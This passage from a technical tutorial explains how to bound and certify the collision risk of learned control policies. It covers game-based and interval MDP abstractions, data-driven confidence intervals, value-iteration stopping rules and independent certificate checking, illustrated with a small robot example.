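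In most of their experiments they design a controller, but in one they verify a fixed controller that regulates the temperature of up to four rooms. With four rooms and 20,737 states, the average gap between the upper and lower bounds on the probability of success fell from 0.150 to 0.021. Over 100 randomly chosen start regions, the average certified risk of failure fell from 0.143 to 0.025, while simulated runs almost never failed. Building the model took slightly less time than building the interval MDP, but solving the model took 6.8 minutes instead of 1.1.

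### Repairing a policy that fails

If the bound is too high even after refinement, the designer has to change the policy. Retraining can introduce new failures elsewhere. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec et al., 2026) instead uses the failed verification to decide which actions to change. Its method, ReachECO, works on controllers that take one fixed action in each of finitely many cells. Its goal is non-probabilistic safety, which means that no run in the abstraction may reach an unsafe state.

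ReachECO computes the reachable boxes step by step. When a box would lead to an unsafe state, it searches for another action from that box that lets the controller continue safely. If none exists, for instance because a car is already too fast to stop, it goes back one step and looks for a change that keeps the controller safe for one step longer, repeating this as often as necessary. This search is a small game in which the controller picks an action and the opponent picks any box the action can lead to. Repairs for different failures may require different actions in the same cell, so a constraint solver finds one assignment that satisfies them all. ReachECO then repeats the verification from the earliest step the changes affect.

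Kresse and colleagues prove that any controller the method returns is safe for the certified number of steps. In a cruise-control task, the method repaired all five trained controllers and certified them for unlimited time. The repairs raised the average reward from 2,434 to 3,861. On a smaller version of the task, the method took 3 seconds on average when given the exact set of states from which a collision is unavoidable, and 163 seconds when no such set was provided or learned.

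In another task, a controller for a simulated car stayed safe in all 1,000 simulations, but verification found a possible violation after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds and certified the result. The simulated runs almost never visited some of those cells. The violation may have been a rare real failure or an artefact of boxes that were too large, but the repair removes it either way.

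## Bounding the error that the abstraction adds

A finite abstraction treats many real states as one, so the risk computed from it is usually somewhat wrong. The fourth step of the procedure bounds this error.

### Why an average is not a bound

Suppose the unsafe probability is 0 in one half of a region and 0.3 in the other half. Averaging gives the region a risk of 0.15, which is correct if the robot is equally likely to be anywhere in the region. But an environment that can influence where the robot enters will steer it into the half where the risk is 0.3. A designer who relied on the average would then approve a robot that exceeds a risk limit of 0.2.

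Averaging can also overestimate the risk. *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* (Schmidt, Weininger and colleagues, 2026) gives a small MDP in which the highest probability of reaching a target is 0.6. Merging two states and averaging their transition probabilities changes this to 0.5. Merging a third state as well changes it to 1, because the player can then repeat one action until it succeeds. In the paper's experiments, averaged models often led to nearly optimal policies, so averaging can help a designer find a good policy. But it cannot support a certificate, because the averaged model contains no information about the size or direction of its error.

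### Separating the two kinds of choice

Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, in *Game-based Abstraction for Markov Decision Processes*, divide the states of an MDP into regions and use a second player to represent the uncertainty about which real state in a region the system is in. In each round of the abstract game, this grouping player picks a real state from the current region. The environment then picks one of the moves available in that state, and chance picks the next region. The probability of reaching a region is the total probability of reaching the real states in it under that move.

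The game can be much smaller than the MDP even though the grouping player picks real states. Two states in a region count as one option if their moves lead to the same regions with the same probabilities.

Let δ_π(s, b)(R′) be the probability that the environment's move b leads from state s to region R′, with the policy already folded in. Unsafe regions have the value 1, and for every other region R,

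upper(R) = max over s in R of max_b Σ_R′ δ_π(s, b)(R′) · upper(R′),

lower(R) = min over s in R of max_b Σ_R′ δ_π(s, b)(R′) · lower(R′).

Both are least fixed points. In the first equation both players maximise, so they act as a single player. In the second, the grouping player is Min and the environment is Max, so the model is a true two-player game. Kwiatkowska and colleagues assume that no region mixes safe and unsafe states.

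The upper value is a valid bound for the same reason as in the interval MDPs of the previous step. For the lower value, take any real state s in R. The grouping player could pick s, so

lower(R) ≤ max_b Σ_R′ δ_π(s, b)(R′) · lower(R′).

If lower(R′) is at most the true risk of every state in R′, then the right-hand side is at most the true risk of s. By induction on the number of steps, starting from 0, lower(R) is at most the true risk of every state in R.

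A region with two halves shows why the players have to be separate. The environment has two moves, with these collision probabilities:

| | First move | Second move |
|---|---|---|
| Left half | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Right half | 0 | 0.2 |

The worst-case risk is 0.3 in the left half and 0.2 in the right half, so the game gives bounds of 0.2 and 0.3. If one player picked both the half and the move, the model would give only the range from 0 to 0.3. Most of that range comes from the difference between a friendly and a hostile environment rather than from the abstraction. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe an extreme case in which failure is almost impossible in a friendly environment and almost certain in a hostile one. A single range would then run from nearly 0 to nearly 1 even if the abstraction were nearly exact.

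### What the gap is for

The true worst-case risk of every state in a region lies between the region's two bounds, so the abstraction's error is at most the gap between them. If the upper bound is at or below the designer's limit, the policy passes. If the lower bound for a start region exceeds the limit, the policy fails in the model, and refining the abstraction would not change that result. If the limit lies between the bounds, the abstraction is too coarse to decide.

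Bacci and Parker warn that the interval MDPs of the previous step do not necessarily give a lower bound on the true value, even if one player picks the probabilities to minimise the risk while the other maximises it. One reason is that the maximising player still picks which piece of the region contains the real state, though no real environment controls this. Another is that a region counts as unsafe if it contains a single unsafe state. For a valid lower bound, the minimising player must also pick the piece, and a region may count as unsafe only if all its states are unsafe.

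Kwiatkowska and colleagues tested their method on Zeroconf, a protocol that lets devices on a local network choose their own addresses, and found the game was significantly smaller than the original model. *A Game-based Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (Kattenbelt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2010) automates the method with a loop that solves the game, uses the bounds to decide which regions to split, and repeats. The researchers report small and precise abstractions for many case studies. However, their prototype built the whole MDP before shrinking it, so it could not handle models too large to build.

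Schmidt and colleagues compared averaging, interval MDPs and games on the same regions, using standard benchmarks with around 10,000 states. The ranges from interval MDPs and games always contained the true value, as the theory requires. The games mostly gave narrower ranges, and the two bounds often coincided. With the best of three ways to form regions, the gap was small on 10 of 14 benchmarks, but all three ways required solving the full model first. When they reused grouping rules from small models on larger ones, the abstractions stayed small, but the resulting policies were often worse and sometimes as bad as possible.

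Games have a particular advantage over interval MDPs when the agent still has choices. Suppose braking is safe in the left half of a region and causes a collision with probability 0.3 in the right half, while swerving is safe on the right and has a risk of 0.3 on the left. An interval MDP records only that each action's risk is between 0 and 0.3, so its upper bound is 0.3. In the game, the grouping player must pick a half before the agent acts, so the agent always has a safe action and the bound is 0. This bound is valid only for an agent that can tell the halves apart. An agent that always brakes may still have a risk of 0.3.

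### The running example with intervals

In the four-state robot model, *shadow* leads to a collision with probability exactly 0.15. With a real network, the designer would have only bounds on the policy's action probabilities, and these turn the 0.15 into an interval. Let u be the unsafe probability of *shadow*, with the remaining 1 − u leading back to *clear*. The environment always prefers *crowd* in *clear*, so the equations are

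x(clear) = 0.5 · x(close),

x(close) = max(0.2, u + (1 − u) · x(clear)).

If the environment always shadows, solving for x(clear) gives u/(1 + u). If it always presses, the risk is 0.100 whatever u is.

| Interval for u | Lower bound from *clear* | Upper bound from *clear* | Limit of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 to 0.20 | 0.100 | 0.167 | undecided |
| 0.13 to 0.17 | 0.115 | 0.145 | certified |

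In the first row, the upper bound is 0.20/1.20 ≈ 0.167. For the lower bound, Min sets u to 0.10, which lowers the risk that shadowing creates to 0.10/1.10 ≈ 0.091. The environment then does better by pressing, so the lower bound is 0.100. The limit of 0.15 lies between the two bounds, so the designer has to refine the abstraction.

In the second row, shadowing is the environment's best move at both ends of the interval. The bounds on the risk are 0.13/1.13 ≈ 0.115 and 0.17/1.17 ≈ 0.145, so the robot stays within its limit. The exact risk for u = 0.15, about 0.130, lies inside both ranges.

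The formula also gives the precision needed. Since u/(1 + u) ≤ 0.15 exactly when u ≤ 0.15/0.85 ≈ 0.176, the designer can stop splitting regions once the upper end of the interval is below 0.176. If the limit were 0.09, no refinement would help, because pressing alone causes more collisions than that.

### How a small error grows with time

Gracia and Lahijanian note that ordinary MDP abstractions typically give each transition a single probability and state an error margin separately. Users then calculate how the error accumulates and combine it with the final result, which gives looser guarantees than an interval MDP with the error built in.

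The usual measure of the error in one step is the total variation distance. For two distributions P and Q, it is the largest difference between their probabilities for the same set of next states, which equals ½ Σ |P(s′) − Q(s′)|. If a function x takes values between 0 and 1, its averages under P and Q differ by at most this distance.

Let x_k(s) be the true worst-case risk within k steps, and let y_k(s) be the same risk in an approximate model with transition probabilities δ̂. Suppose the two models agree on which states are unsafe, and their next-state distributions are at most ε apart for every state and every environment move. Then x_k and y_k differ by at most kε.

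The proof is by induction. For k = 0, both risks are 1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere. For k ≥ 1 and a fixed move b,

Σ δ_π · x_{k−1} − Σ δ̂ · y_{k−1} = Σ (δ_π − δ̂) · x_{k−1} + Σ δ̂ · (x_{k−1} − y_{k−1}),

where every sum runs over the next states. The first sum on the right is at most ε in size, because x_{k−1} lies between 0 and 1. The second is at most (k − 1)ε by assumption. The total for each move is therefore at most kε, and taking the maximum over moves cannot increase the difference.

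A designer who computes a risk of 0.03 over 50 steps, with ε = 0.0002, can certify a risk of at most 0.03 + 50 × 0.0002 = 0.04.

Without a time limit, kε grows past 1 and the guarantee becomes empty. This can really happen, however small ε is. Suppose a robot never fails, but the model contains a spurious failure with probability one in a million per step. This may occur because a successor region slightly overlaps the unsafe states. The model's risk after k steps is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^k:

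| Steps | True risk | Risk in the model |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0 | 0.00995 |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 0.632 |
| no limit | 0 | 1 |

For a robot that makes ten decisions per second, a million steps take about 28 hours. The error can also go the other way. If the real robot has this failure chance and the model leaves it out, the model gives a risk of 0 when the true risk is 1. An abstraction that rounds tiny probabilities down to 0 is therefore unsafe for tasks with no time limit.

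### What stops the growth

In a finite model, the error stays bounded even without a deadline if play is certain to end under every environment strategy. Let D(s) be the difference between the true and approximate risks in state s. The argument above shows that D(s) is at most ε plus the average of D over the next states, and D is 0 once play has ended. Each step before the end therefore adds at most ε, so the total error is at most εT, where T is the largest expected number of steps under any environment strategy. T is finite under these conditions.

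In the running example, the environment makes crossings longest by playing *crowd* and *shadow*. The expected number of steps from *clear*, T, then satisfies T = 1 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.85T), so T ≈ 2.61. Changing u from 0.15 to 0.20 is an error of 0.05 in one transition, so the risk can change by at most 2.61 × 0.05 ≈ 0.13. It actually rises by only 0.036, from 0.130 to 0.167, partly because the error occurs only in *close*.

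A robot that keeps starting new crossings has no such limit. If, as before, it retires with probability 0.01 after each safe crossing, it makes at most 100 crossings on average, and its lifetime error is at most about 261ε.

For agents that run indefinitely, the remedy is a proved safe region, which is a set of abstract states that contains no unsafe states and has no transitions out. Once a run enters this set, its risk is exactly 0 from then on, whatever the probabilities inside the set are. The designer can treat the set like *goal* and count only the errors made before the run reaches it. This requires proof that transitions out of the set are impossible, not just an estimate that their probability is below one in a million.

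### Models estimated from data

So far, we have assumed that the designer knows how the environment responds to each action. If the model is instead estimated from data, the certificate has the form "with confidence 1 − β, the unsafe probability is at most p". Here p bounds the probability that a future run is unsafe, given the randomness in the policy's choices and the noise. The confidence level accounts for the randomness in the data. If many teams each collected their own data and used the same method, at most a fraction β of them would get an invalid bound.

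A very small p gives little assurance if β is large. Suppose a company deploys a robot only if the robot's bound is at most p. The probability that the company deploys a robot and its first run is unsafe is at most β + p, because the data are misleading with probability at most β, and if the bound holds, the run is unsafe with probability at most p. With p = 0.001 and 95% confidence (β = 0.05), this sum is 0.051, and almost all of it comes from β.

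To build an interval MDP from data, one counts how often each transition occurs and computes a confidence interval for its probability. A common choice is the Clopper–Pearson interval. If an event occurs m times in n independent trials, the upper end of the interval is the probability at which m or fewer occurrences would have a chance of only β/2. For m = 0 this gives

(1 − p)ⁿ = β/2, or p = 1 − (β/2)^(1/n).

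After 100 trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure probability is 0.036 at 95% confidence. Setting the limit to 0, the observed frequency, would repeat the mistake from Baheri and Wei's file-system experiment.

The certificate requires all the intervals to be correct. If a model has 10,000 intervals, allowing each an error probability of β/10,000 keeps the chance that any of them is wrong to at most β. For 100 trials without a failure, this raises the upper limit only from 0.036 to 0.121, because the limit depends on the logarithm of the allowed error probability.

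Showing that an unobserved transition has probability below one in a million, at the same confidence, takes far more data: about 13 million trials for that transition alone. Even then, the limit is above 0, because counting can't prove that a transition is impossible, so an unlimited run could still end in failure.

These intervals also require that the trials be independent and that the noise have the same distribution during data collection and deployment. The samples must support a claim about every state in a region. If a tester places a robot at random points in a region and counts collisions, the confidence interval applies only to the average collision probability over the region, not to the probability at the worst point.

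### Two hundred million samples

In *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, Nazeri, Badings and colleagues (2025) avoid the averaging problem by assuming a Lipschitz constant. This is a known limit on how much the next state can change for a given change in the current state or control input, with the noise held fixed. Around each observed next state, they draw a box large enough to contain the next state from every other point of the starting region under the same noise. To bound the probability of reaching a given region, they count the boxes that lie entirely inside it for the lower limit and all the boxes that touch it for the upper limit.

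The method was tested on a simulated car that has to reach a parking area without hitting obstacles, with no time limit. The test used 200 million samples, each consisting of a position, a control input and the next position. The model had 144 regions of nine cells each and 121 possible inputs, which left about 1,275 samples for each combination of cell and input. Each interval had an error probability of 0.05/10,000, so the whole model was correct with at least 95% confidence. Building it took 72 minutes, and solving it took less than a second.

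Without the smaller cells, the boxes were so large that the guarantee was vacuous, even with 200 million samples. The error came from the size of the regions, so more data would not have removed it.

Nazeri and colleagues use their model to design a controller, but the same intervals could bound the risk of a fixed policy. The result depends heavily on the Lipschitz constant. If the assumed value is too low, the boxes are too small and the stated confidence is wrong, with no warning in the output.

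### A policy that sees through a camera

Camera images are harder, because nobody has an exact model of how a scene turns into pixels. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) leave the images out of the model. They record how far the vision network's position estimates are from the true positions and treat these errors as random.

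Peper and colleagues' main test uses Mountain Car, a standard task in which a weak car must build momentum to climb a hill. A vision network estimates the car's position from a noisy image, and a learned policy chooses the throttle. They divided the positions and speeds into 1,008 tiles, collected 100 observations in each, and built an interval MDP with about 23,000 transitions. For two start states, they obtained a lower bound of 0.9991 on the probability of reaching the top within 200 steps.

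That bound is less impressive than it looks because, in both start states, the car is already on the final slope, moving fast, and only about three or four steps from the goal. The algorithm also divides the allowed error probability among the possible estimates within one tile, but not among the 1,008 tiles, so the confidence level does not ensure that the intervals in all tiles are correct at once. Within a tile, there is no Lipschitz bound to extend the observations to the worst position.

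In a simpler test, an agent with noisy estimates had to reach a waypoint without hitting a barrier. With 576 tiles and 200 estimates in each, the lower bounds on success ranged from 0.69 to 0.84 across ten start positions. Simulated runs under the same noise always succeeded, so most of the certified risk of 0.16 to 0.31 was probably error from the abstraction. In a separate comparison, reducing the tile width from one unit to half a unit raised the bound from 0.036 to 0.9998. The higher figure is hard to reconcile with the main test's 0.69 to 0.84, since both used the same tile size and confidence level.

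Peper and colleagues also test whether a model built in one environment still applies in another. For each tile, they combine new observations with a uniform prior to compute the probability that the new error distribution lies within the old intervals, then report the median over all tiles. This median was between 0.65 and 0.78 when the environment had not changed and 0 for every large shift they tested, so it detects large changes well. However, the median does not show how low the probability falls in the worst half of the tiles, and an adversarial environment would steer the car there. A worst-case certificate needs all the relevant intervals to hold at once. Peper and colleagues considered using the minimum over tiles, but found that tiles with few observations made it too low to be useful.

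### Bounds from data without a confidence level

We can prove from data that a transition is impossible if the noise has known limits. *Incremental Data-Driven Policy Synthesis via Game Abstractions* (Sağlam, Nazeri and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the next state is f(x, u) plus noise, where f is an unknown function with a known Lipschitz constant and the noise always stays within a known range.

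Suppose the state is one number, the Lipschitz constant is 1, and the noise lies between −0.1 and 0.1. An observed step from 0 to 0.5 shows that, for the same control input, f(0.2) lies between 0.2 and 0.8, because noise changes the result by at most 0.1 and moving the starting state from 0 to 0.2 changes it by at most 0.2. A second step with that input, from 0.3 to 0.45, shows that f(0.2) lies between 0.25 and 0.65. This range lies inside the first, so it replaces it. Further observations may shrink the range but cannot widen it.

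From these ranges, Sağlam and colleagues compute which regions each action can reach and which it is sure to reach if the agent repeats it often enough. They use the result to build a game between the controller and the environment. Because the ranges only shrink, the set of states from which the controller can achieve its goal with probability 1 only grows, and the method can update an old solution instead of starting again.

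The method determines only whether the controller can achieve a goal with probability 1, so it gives no numerical risk. But unlike frequency counts, these ranges could supply the proved safe region that a long-running agent needs. This requires the designer to be sure of the noise's range, and Gaussian noise, the usual assumption in engineering, has no finite range.

### Learned groupings and approximate bisimulation

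Most of the methods above divide the state space into boxes or tiles, which becomes impractical when a state has many variables. An alternative is to group states by their behaviour. A probabilistic bisimulation is a grouping in which any two states in the same group are either both safe or both unsafe and, for every move, have the same probability of reaching each group. Replacing each group with a single state then adds no error.

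Exact agreement is rare in systems with continuous states. An approximate bisimulation therefore allows a difference of up to ε in total variation between the probabilities with which two states in a group reach the other groups. The finite model can use the probabilities of any one state in the group, or their average. By the same induction as before, the model's risk over k steps is within kε of the true risk, so the designer adds kε to the computed risk to get a valid bound. If each run continues with probability at most γ after every step, its expected length is at most 1/(1 − γ), and the added error is at most ε/(1 − γ).

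The average of 0.15 at the start left out the error ε. If one half of the region fails with probability 0 in the next step and the other with probability 0.3, ε is 0.3. Adding it to the average gives a bound of 0.45, which is valid but loose. Averaging is acceptable when the designer has proved that ε is small.

A neural network can learn such a grouping by mapping each state, or each camera image, to one of a limited number of codes. Training rewards it for giving the same code to states that behave alike. This can produce far fewer abstract states than a grid, because the network can ignore details that don't affect what happens next.

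Proving ε is difficult because training measures only the average error over sampled states, usually those the policy visits in its normal surroundings. An average error of 0.001 is compatible with an error of 0.1 in 1% of the sampled states. If the environment is fixed and resembles the training conditions, the average can still support a statistical bound, provided the samples are independent or nearly so. If the environment chooses its moves, the designer needs to bound the largest error over all reachable states, including those that normal operation never visits. This requires either a proof about the learned grouping, for example from bounds on the network's outputs over whole regions, or a Lipschitz constant that extends the measurements to every state.

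## Solving the game and checking the answer

The fifth step of the procedure computes the worst-case risk in the finite model and compares it with the designer's limit. The solver's answer can serve as a certificate only if the designer knows it is not below the model's true worst-case risk.

### Value iteration

Value iteration starts with a guess for every state and repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the equations. For Reach, the guess is 1 in *unsafe* and 0 everywhere else. The robot's equations are

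x(clear) = max(0.1 · x(close), 0.5 · x(close))

x(close) = max(0.2, 0.15 + 0.85 · x(clear)).

Each round computes both numbers from those of the round before. Starting from (0, 0) for (*clear*, *close*), the rounds give

(0, 0.2), (0.1, 0.2), (0.1, 0.235), (0.1175, 0.235), …

and the limit is (3/23, 6/23), about (0.130, 0.261).

The computed risk approaches the true risk from below, because k rounds include only collisions within k steps. An analyst who stopped after four rounds would report a risk of 0.1175 and wrongly approve the robot for a limit of 0.12. Iterating Safe from 1 gives 1 minus each of these values, so it overstates the chance of staying safe by the same amount.

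Many solvers stop when the values barely change from one round to the next, which can happen far from the true answer. The value for *clear*, for example, doesn't change at all between the second and third rounds, when it is still well below 0.130. Checking the largest change over all states is better but still not enough. Suppose that in each step someone hits a parked robot with probability 10⁻⁷ and switches it off for good with probability 10⁻⁷. The two events are equally likely, so the true risk is 1/2. The first round raises the computed risk from 0 to 10⁻⁷, and a solver that stops at changes below one in a million would return 10⁻⁷. A solver that waited for the relative change to fall below one in a million would stop at about 0.083. Kelmendi, Krämer and colleagues (2018) warn in *Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* that tools with such stopping rules can return arbitrarily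 imprecise results.

Convergence is faster when play ends sooner. Near the limit, the environment's best moves are *crowd* and *shadow*, and two rounds multiply the robot's remaining error by 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.425. For the parked robot, one round multiplies the error by 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁷, so convergence takes millions of rounds. *Algorithms for Linear Equations* (Chatterjee, Luo and colleagues, 2026) refines the analysis of value iteration for reachability with the spectral gap, which measures how far this kind of factor is from 1.

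In theory, one can calculate in advance how many iterations are enough, run them, and then round the result to the exact value. Kelmendi and colleagues explain that this number is always exponential in the number of states, so the method is infeasible even for small games.

### Iterating from above

A second run can supply an upper bound by starting with 1 in every state except *goal*, which keeps the value 0. The true value lies between the two runs at every stage, so if they converge, the solver can stop once the gap is small enough. This method is called bounded value iteration or interval iteration.

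The last column of the table is for a model with one more move. As in an earlier variant of the example, a person in *close* may *wait*, which leaves the robot in *close* for another step.

| Round | From below | From above | From above, with *wait* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| 1 | (0, 0.2) | (0.5, 1) | (0.5, 1) |
| 2 | (0.1, 0.2) | (0.5, 0.575) | (0.5, 1) |
| 3 | (0.1, 0.235) | (0.288, 0.575) | (0.5, 1) |
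| 4 | (0.1175, 0.235) | (0.288, 0.394) | (0.5, 1) |
| 9 | (0.128, 0.259) | (0.1425, 0.285) | (0.5, 1) |

Without *wait*, the risk from *clear* is between 0.128 and 0.1425 after nine rounds, so the robot meets its limit of 0.15 and the solver can stop. With *wait*, the upper bound never falls below 0.5. The equation for *close* now includes x(close) as an option, so an upper bound of 1 there never decreases. The true risk is still 0.130, because waiting forever causes no harm.

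The cause is an end component, a set of states in which play can stay forever and reach any state from any other. Here it is the state *close* with the move *wait*. In an MDP, a solver can remove end components before it starts. If the environment makes every choice, it can move between any two states of an end component with probability 1, so all these states have the same risk. The solver merges them into one state and deletes the moves that stay inside the component. For the robot, this deletes *wait*. A graph search finds the largest end components in polynomial time.

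In an interval MDP, if a transition out of a set has a lower limit of 0, the opponent can set its probability to 0 and keep play inside the set. The search for end components has to allow for this.

### End components with two players

Merging can give wrong answers when both players have choices inside an end component. Suppose a robot that still has choices stands at a junction and can go left or right. In either corridor, people can send it back to the junction or let it through. Its collision risk is then 0.3 on the left and 0.6 on the right. The equations are

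x(junction) = min(x(left), x(right)),

x(left) = max(0.3, x(junction)),

x(right) = max(0.6, x(junction)).

The true risks are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6, because the robot can always go left. Iteration from above stays at 1 in all three states. Merging all three would let the people choose the more dangerous exit from anywhere, so the solver would return 0.6 even for the junction. The solver should merge only the junction and the left corridor.

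This requires knowing which corridor is safer, which the solver is still computing. If the corridors were equally risky, the bounds might approach each other without the solver ever being able to confirm it. Kelmendi and colleagues therefore work on the original game. In each round, their algorithm uses the current lower bounds to guess which moves Min prefers and finds the end components that these moves allow. It then lowers the upper bound of every state in such a component to the highest upper bound among Max's exits from it.

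This is valid even if the guess is wrong, because Min can keep choosing moves that stay inside the component. Play then either stays there forever, which counts as 0, or leaves through an exit that Max picks. The component containing the junction and the left corridor has one exit for Max, with risk 0.3, so both upper bounds drop to 0.3.

Kelmendi and colleagues proved that both bounds converge to the value, which gave turn-based games their first practical stopping rule. A second version of the algorithm uses simulated runs to choose which states to update. Unvisited states count as 0 in the lower bound and 1 in the upper bound, so the result is valid even if the algorithm never explores part of the model. In their experiments, either the guarantees added negligible time or the simulations reduced the extra time. *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Stochastic Games with Quantitative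 Objectives* (Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Weininger, 2023) extended the approach to total rewards and long-run averages.

### Simultaneous moves

When players move at the same time, each round of value iteration has to solve a small matrix game in every state, usually by linear programming. Grobelna and colleagues use a snowball game with slippery ground. A runner who runs while the opponent waits gets home, stays in place or falls and gets wet, each with probability 1/3. If x is the runner's chance of getting home from the hiding place, the matrix is

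| | Opponent throws | Opponent waits |
|---|---|---|
| Runner runs | 0 | (1 + x)/3 |
| Runner hides | 1 | x |

If x is at least 1/2, hiding is at least as good as running against either move. The opponent's best reply to hiding is to wait, which leaves x unchanged. Every number from 1/2 to 1 therefore solves the equation, and iteration from above stays at 1 even though the true value is 1/2.

Two earlier stopping rules for such games were wrong. One could return upper bounds below the true value, which would make a certificate invalid, and the other failed to converge in games with end components. Grobelna and colleagues (2025) gave the first correct rule, which recursively breaks end components down into smaller ones. Value iteration still needs a doubly exponential number of rounds in the worst case. Every state in the games that prove this has value 1, so the upper bound is exact from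 the start, but the lower bound rises extremely slowly.

### Requirements that never end

For Patrol, which asks the robot to keep returning to its charger, the least and greatest solutions of the equations can both be wrong. Suppose the robot can get stuck at the charger or in a corridor. Each of these two states has the equation x = x, so the least solution gives 0 for both and the greatest gives 1 for both. But the correct value is 1 at the charger and 0 in the corridor.

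One can follow the formula by running the inner loop to convergence in every round of the outer loop. Stopping the inner loop early gives results that may be above or below the true value, because the inner loop approaches its limit from below while the outer loop approaches from above.

*Value Iteration for Stochastic Parity Games* (Phalakarn and Hasuo, 2026) gives the first bounded value iteration for turn-based games with such requirements. The algorithm repeatedly uses its current bounds to select parts of the game and computes where each player can win with probability 1 in those parts. It then adjusts the bounds so that no player stays forever in a region where the opponent is sure to win. The paper proves that both bounds converge to the true value.

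### Linear programming and strategy iteration

Once the policy is fixed, linear programming can find the exact answer. The program minimises the sum of x(s) over all states, subject to x(s) ≥ 0, x(unsafe) = 1 and

x(s) ≥ Σ_s′ δ_π(s, b)(s′) · x(s′)

for every other state s and every environment move b. For the robot, the constraints are x(clear) ≥ 0.1 · x(close), x(clear) ≥ 0.5 · x(close), x(close) ≥ 0.2 and x(close) ≥ 0.15 + 0.85 · x(clear). The smallest numbers that satisfy them are 3/23 and 6/23. *Wait* adds the constraint x(close) ≥ x(close), which is always true, so end components cause no difficulty.

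A two-player game doesn't fit this form, because in Min's states x(s) has to be at least the smallest of several averages. Quadratic programming can express this constraint, but Křetínský and colleagues describe current methods for it as either infeasible in practice or exponential. They also say that linear programming performs poorly on large MDPs.

Strategy iteration computes the exact risk of one strategy, switches to better moves wherever they exist, and repeats. Suppose the robot's environment starts with *calm* and *press*, which give risks of 0.02 in *clear* and 0.2 in *close*. *Crowd* is better in *clear*, because 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 is more than 0.02, and switching to it changes the risks to (0.1, 0.2). *Shadow* is now better in *close*, because 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.1 = 0.235 is more than 0.2. Switching again gives risks of (3/23, 6/23), and the method stops because no move improves on them.

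In a game, strategy iteration improves one player's strategy and solves the other player's MDP in each round. Improving both players' strategies in turn may cycle without converging. For a certificate, the designer should improve Min's strategy, because the exact worst case for any Min strategy is at least the game's value. Every round therefore gives an upper bound on that value, even if the designer stops early, and the bound also holds for an agent that uses that round's strategy. If the solver improves Max's strategy instead, its intermediate results are lower bounds, which can't certify safety.

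*Comparison of algorithms for simple stochastic games* (Křetínský, Ramneantu and colleagues, 2022) lists value iteration, strategy iteration and quadratic programming as the three known classes of algorithms for these games. Strategy iteration may take exponentially many rounds. According to Křetínský and colleagues, value iteration is faster than strategy iteration in practice on MDPs and performs about as well on turn-based games.

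### Interval MDPs

Robust value iteration solves an interval MDP by finding the worst allowed probabilities in every round. It gives each next state its minimum probability, then assigns the rest to the riskiest state until that state reaches its maximum, then to the next riskiest, and so on.

Suppose a move has three possible next states:

| Risk of next state | Allowed probability | Worst allowed probability |
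|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 0 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 |

The lower limits add up to 0.7, which leaves a probability of 0.3 to assign. The solver gives 0.2 of this to the riskiest state, which brings it to its upper limit, and the other 0.1 to the second riskiest. The worst average risk is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.27. Most of the computation is sorting the next states by risk, which the solver repeats each round because the order may change.

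### Software

PRISM solves MDPs and interval MDPs, and its extension PRISM-games solves turn-based and concurrent games. Storm, the model checker that Gross and Spieker used for learned policies, solves Markov chains and MDPs. Kelmendi and colleagues reported in 2018 that PRISM and PRISM-games used value iteration by default. By then, PRISM also implemented interval iteration for MDPs, and Storm implemented a version of it guided by simulated runs. Two other game solvers, GAVS+ and GIST, were no longer maintained, and the links in their papers no longer worked.

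A correct stopping rule exists, but a tool may not use it. In 2025, Grobelna and colleagues wrote that practical implementations still stopped when two successive results were close. A designer should therefore choose a method with guaranteed bounds or check the solver's output separately.

### Checking an answer

Checking an answer is much simpler than solving the game. Suppose the proposed upper bounds on the risk are non-negative numbers x(s), one for each state, with x(unsafe) = 1. The checker only has to confirm that x satisfies the inequalities of the linear program, which means that no move raises x on average. By the Knaster–Tarski theorem, x is then at least the true risk in every state. Such an x is an inductive certificate because if it bounds the risk over k steps, then by the inequalities it also bounds the risk over k + 1 steps.

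For the robot, take 0.14 for *clear*, 0.27 for *close*, 1 for *unsafe* and 0 for *goal*.

| Move | Average after the move | Number before the move |
|---|---|---|
| calm | 0.1 × 0.27 = 0.027 | 0.14 |
| crowd | 0.5 × 0.27 = 0.135 | 0.14 |
| press | 0.2 | 0.27 |
| shadow | 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.14 = 0.269 | 0.27 |
| wait | 0.27 | 0.27 |

No average exceeds the number before the move, so the risk from *clear* is at most 0.14 and the robot meets its limit of 0.15. The proof works with or without *wait*, and it doesn't depend on how the numbers were found, whether the solver had converged, or whether the environment remembers the past.

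The checker processes each transition once. It is short enough for a designer to write independently of the solver or to prove correct in a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs. A mistake in the solver can then make the check fail, but it can't lead to a false certificate for the model.

Rounding the exact solution can make it fail the check. Rounding to three decimals gives (0.130, 0.261), which fails because 0.5 × 0.261 = 0.1305, more than 0.130. Rounding up instead gives (0.131, 0.262), which passes. Rounding up doesn't always work in larger models, because raising the number in one state also raises the averages in the states that lead to it.

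If play always ends, a systematic remedy is to add ηT(s) to each x(s), where η > 0 is small and T(s) is the largest expected number of steps from s before play ends. For every move, T(s) is at least 1 plus the average of T after the move, so this leaves at least η to spare in every inequality. For the robot without *wait*, T is about 2.61 in *clear* and 3.22 in *close*. With η = 0.003, the exact solution becomes about (0.138, 0.271), and rounding errors well below 0.003 can no longer invalidate it. The checker should then use exact fractions so that its own arithmetic adds no error.

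Bounded value iteration also produces certificates as it runs. In the MDP without *wait*, each round of iteration from above lowers the values or leaves them unchanged, as the inequalities require. The ninth round's values, (0.1425, 0.285), are therefore already a certificate for the limit of 0.15.

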